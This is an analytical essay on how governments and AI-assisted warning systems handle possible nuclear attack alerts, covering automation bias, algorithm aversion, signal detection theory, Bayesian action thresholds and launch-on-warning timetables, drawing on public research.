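# Hesitating to act on correct AI warnings of nuclear attack, and the trade-off with automation bias

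## The two ways of getting a nuclear attack warning wrong

A nuclear attack warning is a report, drawn from satellites and radars, that nuclear missiles may be heading for a country. The United States and the Soviet Union built large networks to produce such reports during the Cold War, and China is now building its own. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. A government that learns of the launch in the first minutes can alert its forces, move its leaders and, if it chooses, fire its own missiles before enemy warheads destroy them in the ground. Strategists call that last choice launch under attack, or launch on warning. The alternative is to ride out the attack, waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding how to respond.

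People who receive a warning of nuclear attack can over-react or under-react. Over-reaction means acting on a false warning, or acting more strongly than a true one calls for. Under-reaction means failing to act on a correct warning, or acting too late. Over-reaction is the more familiar worry because all the nuclear alarms on record were false, including the 1983 satellite report of five American missiles, which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did not believe. No warning network has yet faced a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody has had to decide whether to believe a correct warning of one.

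Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect both errors. If software could tell a missile from a harmless event better than a human analyst can, people who doubted it would more often be wrong. They would also find it harder to reject the software's judgment when it made a mistake.

### From the satellite to the president

The American chain is the best documented. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found many official American documents on nuclear command but few from China or India.

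Infrared satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, which burn only during the first few minutes of a flight. In Fox News' *Pentagon pursues AI for space war to stop anti-satellite weapons*, a Missile Defense Agency official said the satellite then sends an alert to command and control, computers evaluate it, and a formula gives the missile's speed, path and landing point. The official was speaking of missile defence, but a warning of nuclear attack begins with the same kind of data.

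Large ground radars detect the missile or its warheads once they rise above the horizon, some minutes after satellites detect the launch. Officers call checking one kind of sensor against the other "dual phenomenology". Sunlight glinting off clouds may set off a heat sensor, but it will probably not set off a radar as well. The check takes time, so an officer who waits for radar confirmation is hesitating on purpose. The people who designed the procedure judged this delay worthwhile.

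NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, then interprets the data for North America. Its officers check whether the sensors are working, whether the object could be a test or a space launch, and whether the number and direction of the missiles make sense as an attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present equipment as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. NORAD's commander, or a deputy on duty, states how confident the command is that an attack is under way. Meanwhile, duty officers open an emergency conference, a secure call that starts among the warning and command centres and brings in more senior people, ending with the president, if the evidence holds up.

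*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes what remains to be done at that point. Winnefeld draws on his experience as a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Staff must connect the president to the command system, verify the president's identity and keep the line open. They must explain what the enemy seems to want, which may become clear only slowly or not at all. Then they present the options for a response, with the civilian deaths, the fallout over neighbouring countries and the likely reactions of allies and the attacker. The president may want to consult advisers who are hard to find, and must also consider whether the attack is real or the report results from a technical failure, a procedural mistake or a cyber attack. Only the president can order a launch, and that order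 must then reach the crews. Winnefeld expects that any president will know the system poorly.

The people and systems that carry warnings up and orders down are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Its boundaries are unclear. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. American doctrine requires NC3 to provide warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". Accuracy and timeliness conflict in any real alarm, since greater accuracy usually means waiting for more data.

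### Where AI could enter the chain

Computers have helped warn of nuclear attack for decades. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls the older software "first wave" AI, which follows if-then rules written by human experts. These rules work well in situations their writers foresaw but often work badly in new ones. Newer software uses machine learning, which infers its rules from examples. Developers have no examples from real nuclear attacks, so they would have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations.

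One use for the newer kind is sensor fusion, the merging of many data streams into one picture. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a September 2026 request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The office wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports, and shows the result within five seconds of the data's arrival. The software should also send "confidence-scored alerts" to human analysts or directly to other machines. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools should classify threats, identify who is behind them, and give high-confidence notifications even when the data are degraded. The request shows what kind of product the Pentagon would like, but it covers space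 and missile threats in general, and neither account mentions nuclear warning.

AI can also be used to classify objects. Agahi cites machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The aim was to reduce false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Most of these uses would help operators dismiss false alarms, but a tool they trust for this can also lead them to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

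A stated confidence of 98 per cent can refer to quite different claims. Software might be 98 per cent sure that a hot spot is a rocket, less sure that the rocket is heading for a particular country, and have almost no evidence about whether its owner has started a nuclear war. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect launches well, but that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. The figure also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 98 in 100 of the reports marked 98 per cent turn out to be true. Engineers can check this for rocket launches but not for nuclear attacks. An adversary may also be able to tamper with the figure, since Horowitz and colleagues note that specially crafted data can make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence.

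Published accounts differ on how much of this is in use. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though its arrival in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". Saalman's survey, published five months later, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the equipment into which China has integrated AI, but it relies heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports because official detail is lacking. In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though there was some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. By September, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are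 Critical* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, described AI as already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise.

Much of the disagreement comes from where each author draws the boundary of NC3. Intelligence analysis lies outside it on a strict definition but still shapes what a president hears. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times in November 2026 that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Shanahan's version is more worrying, because the leader may not know that AI has shaped that information. No government has publicly described a machine-learning system now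 in service that warns its leaders that a nuclear attack is under way. The AI-assisted warning is therefore still a projection, though one based on existing programmes.

Two Chinese military researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing suggest that AI could cut the American decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a scenario that nobody has measured. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* explains that the change would come before the launch order, in the information that reaches the people who decide.

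Official promises of human control mostly cover decisions rather than the warnings that inform them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with people, and Clubic reports an American statement of November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that draw on AI. The 2022 US nuclear posture review covers more, as Saalman quotes it as keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the decision to use nuclear weapons as well as executing it. A human-in-the-loop rule specifies who must approve, or may veto, an action that a machine's output supports, but not how far that person should believe the machine. NTI doubts that such control means much if decision makers rely on AI-generated assessments and have no time to decide without them.

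### Winnefeld's four cases

Winnefeld reduces the president's problem to two variables: whether the attack is real, and whether the president orders an immediate launch. If there is no attack and an uncertain president holds back, the result is a close call. If the attack is real and the president overcomes any doubt and launches, the country is in a nuclear war but has responded as planned. Winnefeld calls the other two cases disasters. In one, the attack is real, but the president is unsure and does not launch. In the other, there is no attack, but the president launches.

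The two errors are not equally harmful, and Winnefeld does not claim that they are. A mistaken launch starts a nuclear war, while a failure to launch adds harm to a war the enemy has already begun, and how much it adds depends on what survives. Winnefeld says the missiles on submarines are the most survivable part of the American force, so waiting would not disarm the country. The greater danger in waiting is that the attack kills the president or breaks the command system before any order goes out, and Winnefeld thinks it would be very hard to get a usable decision from a successor.

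The claim that presidents would often be unsure is based on the many exercises Winnefeld has watched. That is better evidence than most people can offer, but Winnefeld gives no counts or records, and an exercise cannot reproduce the fear a real warning would cause. Winnefeld also blames the belief that a president can only launch at once or do nothing, and proposes a third option, in which a response takes effect some hours later unless the president cancels it.

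The military calls this the "always-never dilemma". As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, nuclear organisations must always be ready to launch at a moment's notice and must never allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom they cite, considers it effectively impossible to fully meet both demands.

### What a warning can prompt

A warning can lead to several smaller steps before the last one, launching missiles, and hesitation means something different at each.

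Convening the emergency conference is the least risky step. If the alarm is false, some officers lose a few minutes. If it is true, a duty officer who waits for better data before convening the conference leaves everyone higher up with less time, and one who dismisses the alarm may prevent every later step. Raising the alert level of missile, submarine and bomber crews is a little riskier, mainly because an adversary may notice.

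The next step is to move the leaders, for instance by putting the president on an aircraft. Moving them too late can mean losing the one person with authority to respond. A needless move is disruptive and, in a crisis, may look to outsiders like preparation for a first strike, but it is easy to reverse.

Bombers are a middle case. Commanders can order them to take off or disperse to other airfields so they aren't destroyed on the ground, and can call them back later. Winnefeld notes that the United States rarely keeps its bombers on alert, so the hesitation that matters may come days earlier, when political tension is rising but satellites have not detected a launch.

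Missiles are different because nobody can recall them. Once they have left, a false warning has become a real nuclear attack on someone else.

A president can therefore refuse to launch without under-reacting. Suppose a president receives a correct warning of a few incoming missiles, boards an aircraft, sends the bombers up and holds the land-based missiles until radar confirms the report. That president has acted on the warning in every way that can be undone. Whether holding the missiles was a mistake depends on the size of the attack and on whether launching them would have been a sensible response. A president could also over-react to a correct warning by believing it completely and answering one missile with several hundred.

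### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, one of two habits that can push people towards these errors, is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. A person may follow a wrong alarm, which psychologists call an error of commission, or do nothing because the machine gives no warning, an error of omission. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments that found both. Participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it didn't point out, and they also followed it when their own training suggested that the aircraft might be at risk.

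At the start of the Iraq War in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans made the final decision to fire both times, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators named automation bias as a factor and found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Algorithm aversion, the reverse habit, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues, who use the term "trust gap", draw the idea from experiments by the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and after a mistake they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person. Evidence from soldiers is more limited. One survey found that troops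 who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, but other military personnel disputed that this matched practice in the field.

During the few minutes of a nuclear alarm, Shanahan expects short deadlines, ambiguity and extreme stress to make people trust machines too much, while Winnefeld expects a president full of doubt. Both could be right, since an analyst handles the same display every day and a president has hardly ever rehearsed the procedure. The analyst might pass on a machine's report too readily, and the president might then refuse to believe it.

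Both definitions compare a person's trust with the machine's actual reliability. The operators of a nuclear warning system can count its false alarms, but nobody knows how often it would catch a real attack, so an outsider will struggle to say whether a user trusts it too much or too little.

### Trust and reaction are separate

Too much trust in the machine leads to a mistaken launch, and too little leads to paralysis, only when the machine is reporting an attack. A machine can also indicate that there is no attack, either by labelling an object harmless or by staying silent.

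| | The user trusts the machine | The user distrusts the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine reports an attack** | The user acts. If there is no attack, this is over-reaction. | The user holds back. If the attack is real, this is under-reaction. |
| **The machine reports no attack** | The user holds back. If an attack is under way, this is under-reaction. | The user acts on other grounds. If there is no attack, this is over-reaction. |

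The top row holds the familiar cases. The bottom-right case could arise in a severe crisis, when intelligence agencies expect a strike within days. A radar picks up a rising object, and the software correctly labels it a satellite launch. A commander who suspects a trick, or who remembers that the software was wrong last month, overrules the label and urges the president to respond. If the software has a better record than the commander, this is algorithm aversion, and it makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

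In the bottom-left case, the software classifies a real attack as debris because the attack is unlike anything it has processed before, perhaps following an unusual path or using a new type of missile. An analyst who feels vaguely uneasy checks the screen, sees no alert and does nothing. The delay comes from automation bias, though people usually attribute such delays to distrust of the software.

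Advice to be more sceptical of the warning system can increase or reduce safety. When the system reports an attack, scepticism makes a launch on a false alarm less likely and a missed attack more likely. It has the opposite effects when the system reports no attack. Any rule or training course that changes how much people trust the system will have both sets of effects, in proportions that depend on how often the system raises false alarms and how often it misses real attacks.

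An error does not prove that the user was biased. A user can make a terrible mistake for good reasons, by believing a very reliable machine on the one day it fails or doubting a poor one on the day it happens to be right. To judge the user's decision, we need to know how likely an attack seemed before the machine's report arrived, how much the report should have changed that estimate, and how bad each kind of mistake would have been.

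## How sure a decision maker should be before acting

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to work out how best to pick a faint signal out of background noise, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. The lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* explain it with a radiologist who is looking for a tumour in a scan. The radiologist can report a tumour that is there (a hit), fail to report one that is there (a miss), report one that isn't there (a false alarm) or rightly report none (a correct "no"). These four outcomes match Winnefeld's four cases for a president.

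### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a warning system reduces its sensor data to a single number, x, which measures how much an event looks like an attack. Sunlight on clouds, space launches and electronic faults mostly produce low values of x, while real attacks would mostly produce high ones. A graph of how often each value occurs therefore has two humps, one for harmless events and one for attacks. The humps overlap because some harmless events look like attacks and some attacks would look harmless.

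The operators choose a threshold, c, and the system raises an alarm whenever x is above it. Two probabilities then describe how well it works:

- the hit rate, H = P(x > c, given an attack)
- the false-alarm rate, f = P(x > c, given no attack)

The system misses a fraction 1 − H of real attacks. Raising the threshold c makes false alarms rarer but misses more common, because the same threshold applies whether or not there is an attack.

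Suppose both humps are bell curves of equal width, with their peaks two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the peaks catches 84 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm at 16 per cent of harmless events. Moving the threshold up to the attack peak cuts the false-alarm rate to about 2 per cent but misses half of all attacks. Moving it down to the harmless peak catches 98 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm at half of all harmless events.

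Better sensors or software can improve on all three settings by moving the humps further apart. If the peaks are four standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them gives a hit rate of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called sensitivity, or d′.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) made the same point about air defence. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, requiring less evidence to identify an attack means requiring more evidence to identify a seagull.

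A machine-learning classifier that is better at telling missiles from sunlight increases d′, while an order to treat its alarms with more caution moves only the threshold. Engineers have no real attacks to learn from, so they can only estimate where the attack hump lies, and any figure for d′ is partly a guess.

### The action threshold

Signal detection theory shows which pairs of error rates a system can achieve. Choosing among them requires judging how bad each error is.

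Let p be the decision maker's probability that the attack is real, given all the evidence. Let F be the loss from acting on a false warning, compared with holding back. Let M be the loss from failing to act on a true warning, compared with acting. M includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, not the harm that the attack would do in any case.

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pM. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which happens when p is above

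p* = F / (F + M)

This is the action threshold. The losses in the table are illustrations in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured them.

| Step | F | M | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching missiles | 1,000 | 100 | 0.909 |
| Launching missiles | 1,000 | 10 | 0.990 |
| Launching missiles | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Dispersing bombers | 1 | 100 | 0.010 |

The small difference between the last two missile thresholds matters in practice. A president who launches at exactly 0.990 accepts a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, compared with 1 in 1,000 at 0.999.

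Because bombers can turn back, a 1 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify dispersing them. But a needless dispersal may do more than waste fuel. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe point out in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, a US National Defense University paper, that an enemy that sees bombers take off may face a launch-on-warning decision of its own. In a severe crisis F might therefore be 20 or 50 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold to 17 or 33 per cent.

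Ellsberg (1960) derived a version of this formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* to describe the Soviet choice between striking first and waiting. He used the term "critical risk" for the probability of an American strike above which Soviet leaders would rather strike than wait. If the critical risk is low, striking can look rational even on the ambiguous indications that any warning system occasionally produces.

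One government's weapons can lower another's threshold for striking. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put American missiles on exposed, fixed sites in Europe. Few of them would survive a surprise Soviet attack, so they would add little to the retaliation Soviet leaders had to fear. But they would make an American first strike worse for the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would then see waiting as more dangerous and would need less certainty before striking.

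### What an alarm is worth

The threshold applies to the probability of attack after the alarm. That probability depends on both the system's accuracy and the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 harmless events. Suppose also that in quiet times 1 in 100,000 of the suspicious events it examines is an attack. Ten million events would then include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 1,100 alarms, 99 would be real, so the chance that any one alarm was real would be about 9 per cent.

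In a grave crisis the base rate might be 1 in 100. Ten thousand events would then include 100 attacks. The system would again catch 99 of them and raise about one false alarm, so an alarm would now mean a 99 per cent chance of attack.

These results follow from Bayes' rule. The odds of attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, H/f, which is 9,900 here.

| Base rate (illustrative) | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack if the system stays silent |
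|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 1 in 10,000 |

In quiet times, a president is right not to launch missiles on this alarm, even though the machine is extremely accurate, because a 9 per cent chance of attack is far below every missile threshold in the earlier table. But it is nine times the threshold for dispersing bombers, so a president who does nothing is under-reacting. In the crisis, whether to launch missiles depends on M. The 99 per cent chance of attack is well above the threshold if M is 100, equal to it if M is 10 and below it if M is 1.

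Standley and colleagues combine both steps into one test. A decision maker should act if the likelihood ratio, H/f, is greater than F/M multiplied by the pre-alarm odds against an attack. With F/M at 10 and the quiet-time base rate, that ratio would have to exceed about a million. The imaginary system would need to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, before its alarm alone could justify a launch.

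They similarly conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate can justify launching on warning if the retaliation that follows has no upper limit. Acting can make sense when the sensors show that an attack is small and the harm from a mistaken response is also limited. However, their base rate for attacks is much too crude for a nuclear alarm. They estimate from two centuries of wars that members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have about a 9 per cent chance of being attacked in any year, but most of those wars did not involve nuclear weapons.

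Any real base rate would have to come from intelligence and political judgment, and a crisis distorts that judgment as well as raising the risk of attack. RAND notes that when tension is high, leaders may be more inclined, for psychological or strategic reasons, to launch on indicators that appear credible. Bayes' rule justifies part of that shift because the risk of attack is higher, but it doesn't justify a shift that comes from fear alone.

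### What "high confidence" means

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair on how NORAD reached a "high confidence" assessment. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough. In a crisis, intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough for that assessment. Officers were also ready to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of sabotage, and so as evidence of attack.

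Including intelligence in the confidence label roughly accounts for the base rate, which Bayes' rule requires. But people further up the chain may then count the same intelligence again. For example, a president who hears "high confidence" might become even surer because relations with the enemy are terrible, when those relations were already part of the reason for the label.

A decision maker may also hesitate because they count false alarms twice. Suppose a system reports a 99 per cent chance of attack after correctly allowing for its own false alarms. A president who thinks "these things always turn out to be false" might lower this to 50 per cent. That may feel prudent, but it is a mistake because the 99 per cent figure already accounts for false alarms.

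A machine's stated confidence can also mislead because of how the machine was trained. To teach a classifier what attacks look like, developers may train and test it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. On that mixture, an alarm from the imaginary system above would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The developers could honestly display that figure and describe the system as calibrated, but the figure would be accurate only if half of all suspicious events were attacks. In quiet times, the same alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack.

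Testers need many cases to check calibration. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm. A global satellite network could perhaps record that many, but it could not supply the real attacks needed to check the hit rate. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write that even nuclear crises have been too few to train a machine-learning system well. They also cite the Chinese researcher Lu Chuanying, who expects people to doubt the decisions of AI in nuclear control systems in an emergency because the AI is opaque.

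Such doubt is rational if the user has a specific reason to think the figure is too high for this event. For example, the figure may be based on the wrong base rate, it may be only the probability that the object is a rocket, or the event may be unlike anything in the tests. Doubt is harmless if the user's lower probability is still on the same side of the action threshold. Doubt becomes algorithm aversion when the user has good evidence that the figure is calibrated for events like this one, has no information that the machine lacks, and still puts the chance of attack far lower.

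### Waiting for more evidence

In a real alarm, the decision maker can often wait a few minutes for data from another sensor before choosing whether to act. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new data could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than a better decision would prevent.

The imaginary system can illustrate both conditions. Suppose a satellite raises the alarm when the base rate is 1 in 1,000, so the chance of attack is 90.8 per cent. With F at 1,000 and M at 100, the threshold for launching is 90.9 per cent, so the president has almost equal reason to launch or hold back. A radar will report in a few minutes. It confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the satellite's. The probability of attack rises to 99.9 per cent if the radar confirms it and falls to 50 per cent if it doesn't.

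Launching at once has an expected loss of 92, and not launching at all has an expected loss of 91. Waiting and then following the radar has an expected loss of about 10, plus 0.82 times the loss the delay causes if the attack is real. If the delay causes a loss of 20, the total is about 26, so waiting is by far the best choice. If the enemy's warheads would destroy the missiles during the wait, the delay causes the full loss of 100 and waiting has no advantage.

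If the base rate rises to 1 in 100 with everything else unchanged, the satellite alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack. If the radar then fails to confirm it, the probability drops to 91.0 per cent, still just above the threshold. The president would launch regardless of what the radar showed, so waiting for it has a downside and no benefit.

The benefit also shrinks if the two sensors can fail together. A program that merged satellite and radar data could introduce the same error into both reports, and two matching reports would then be little better as evidence than one.

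Barrett and colleagues roughly estimate how much decision time leaders lose by waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack. They distinguish between two terms that strategists often use interchangeably. In their usage, launch on warning requires evidence from one kind of sensor, and launch under attack requires evidence from both satellites and radars. For Russian leaders who see land-based missiles coming, their most likely estimates are 16 minutes to decide under launch on warning (range 9 to 23) and 11 minutes under launch under attack (range 2 to 20), a difference of about five minutes. Missiles from a nearby submarine might leave no time to decide.

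They assume that the United States and Russia require both kinds of sensor in calm periods and only one in a crisis. Requiring less evidence in a crisis is consistent with Bayes' rule, because an attack is more likely then and less evidence is needed to reach the same probability. But the lower requirement also means that the check against false alarms is weakest when leaders are most ready to believe them.

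Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, present a calculation for deciding when an intelligence analyst should alert leaders to a possible attack. As each signal arrives, the analyst updates the probability of each kind of attack, estimates when it would come, and compares the expected loss from alerting leaders now with the expected loss from waiting for the next signal. In the model, an alert that arrives too late for the planned response counts as a missed alert.

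Blum and Paté-Cornell apply this approach to the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American listeners last picked up radio signals that they attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers on 26 November. Analysts then reported no sign that the fleet was moving. But two American commanders had written in March 1941 that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without warning from intelligence, so radio silence was more likely if the carriers were heading there than if they were not. They conclude that the silence was quite informative and that the analysts misread it.

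Their model fits a nuclear alarm less well because it assumes that an attack will come sooner or later, so that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption may have been reasonable for the Pacific in late 1941, but with nuclear alarms the main reason for waiting is that there may be no attack.

### Models of launch on warning

Few published models count both errors. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) is the most direct. It compares four American policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, Paté-Cornell and Neu calculate the probability of an accidental nuclear strike, and the probability that the country cannot respond because its command system has failed or the attack has destroyed part of its forces. A government can then see how much launching before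 impact, rather than after it, would raise the first risk and lower the second. They describe their treatment of how many weapons would survive as very crude.

Barrett and colleagues model only false alarms. They build a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to produce an accident, and fill it with American alarm data from 1977 to 1983 and estimates of how often crises occur. Their mean estimate is a 2 per cent chance per year that the United States or Russia launches on a false alarm, and their median is 0.9 per cent. The 90 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent, so the model leaves the risk very uncertain. The historical record doesn't narrow it much either, because 37 years without such a launch rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, only estimates above about 8 per cent a year.

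The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because leaders would have longer to resolve an alarm. If both lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. But the model does not count attacks that leaders fail to answer, so a policy of ignoring every alarm would score perfectly. In its summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says that further work must examine how both measures affect other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before anyone recommends them.

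Schelling's model adds a second government. Each side chooses how sensitive to make its warning system, knowing that a system that misses fewer attacks will also cause more mistaken launches. If one side grows more afraid of attack, it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. The other side is now more likely to suffer a mistaken attack, so it makes its own system more sensitive too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments shrink or keep growing. F is therefore larger than a government considering only its own system might suppose, because a more sensitive warning system also makes the enemy's system more dangerous.

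By the same reasoning, hesitation can make the other side less likely to strike first. Schelling notes in a footnote that an armed householder has less reason to shoot first if he knows the burglar's gun may not fire. A government that its enemy knows to be slow to launch might likewise calm a crisis. Standley and colleagues describe the opposite effect. An enemy that learns a warning system often misses attacks has less to fear from the forces that depend on it, so attacking becomes more attractive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the enemy would attack mainly out of fear or because it saw an advantage.

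### Whether the two losses fit on one scale

Many people will object that F and M are not quantities. F includes millions of deaths in another country, caused by a deliberate order given in error. M may include the loss of missiles, the collapse of the command system, or further attacks that retaliation might have stopped. Standley and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only combat deaths, which leaves out civilians and everything else people value. Blum and Paté-Cornell allow several kinds of loss, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

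The usual reply is that the formula needs only the ratio of F to M, and that anyone who makes the decision implies a ratio, even if they refuse to name it. A president who would launch at a 95 per cent chance of attack but not at 90 per cent is behaving as if a mistaken launch were between 9 and 19 times as bad as a missed response. This reply answers people who think they can avoid the comparison, but it doesn't show that any particular ratio is right. Some people also hold that no amount of avoided loss can outweigh the wrong of killing by mistake. For them, F is in effect unlimited and the threshold is 1.

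The probabilities are open to a similar objection. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says they may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence behind them. Suppose a president thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of an attack would be 9 per cent under the first rate and 91 per cent under the second. The overall probability is 83 per cent, rather than the simple average of 50, because an alarm is more likely if attacks are more common. Few people would work that out unaided in a few minutes.

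Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when probabilities are unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. In a nuclear alarm, that habit could lead a president who dreads an accidental war to exaggerate the chance that the alarm is false, and one who dreads a disarming strike to exaggerate the chance that it is true. Ben-Haim proposes doing without probabilities and choosing the option that still meets the most important requirements if the estimates are badly wrong. For an alarm, that would usually favour steps that commanders can reverse.

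Hellman, who applies the risk methods of nuclear power plants to deterrence, argues that estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100 can still be useful. That is true of the action threshold when the decision is not close. In the quiet-time example, a 9 per cent chance of attack would justify launching missiles only if M, the harm of responding late, were about ten times F, the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and hardly anyone believes that it is. In the crisis example, a tenfold error in M would reverse the answer. Ellsberg described this kind of analysis as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

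The most useful of those questions may be whether M is greater than zero. If launching at once would save no lives and prevent no further attack, and the country could respond just as well an hour later, then M is zero and p* is 1. Even a president who was certain that the missiles were real would then have no reason to launch before they landed.

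## What waiting costs if the attack is real

Launching at once would save only what the attack would destroy while the president waited. Analysts estimate this by drawing up a timetable of the attack and the response, then counting the weapons, leaders and communication links that would survive a delay. No real attack has tested their figures, but the timetable is more reliable than any estimate of how likely an attack is, because physics determines missile flight times and launch crews rehearse constantly.

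### The timetable

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a detailed public account of a scenario in which Russia attacks using only land-based missiles and the American president wants to be able to respond before they land. Blair served as a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes |
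| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers reach the president and any advisers they can find |
| 9–10 | A Pentagon duty officer briefs the president on the attack and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the teams confirm the attack |
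| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos in a staggered salvo |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

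The president has about seven minutes on this timetable. Elsewhere in the article Blair says roughly six, which is also the figure President Reagan gave. Radar confirmation arrives during those minutes. The president has seven minutes to consider an attack that both kinds of sensor have detected if confirmation comes at minute 10, but only two if it comes at minute 15.

Warning teams have three minutes to judge the satellite data, but Blair reports that they took eight in the two scariest false alarms of the Cold War. In a real attack, those five extra minutes would leave a president one or two minutes to decide.

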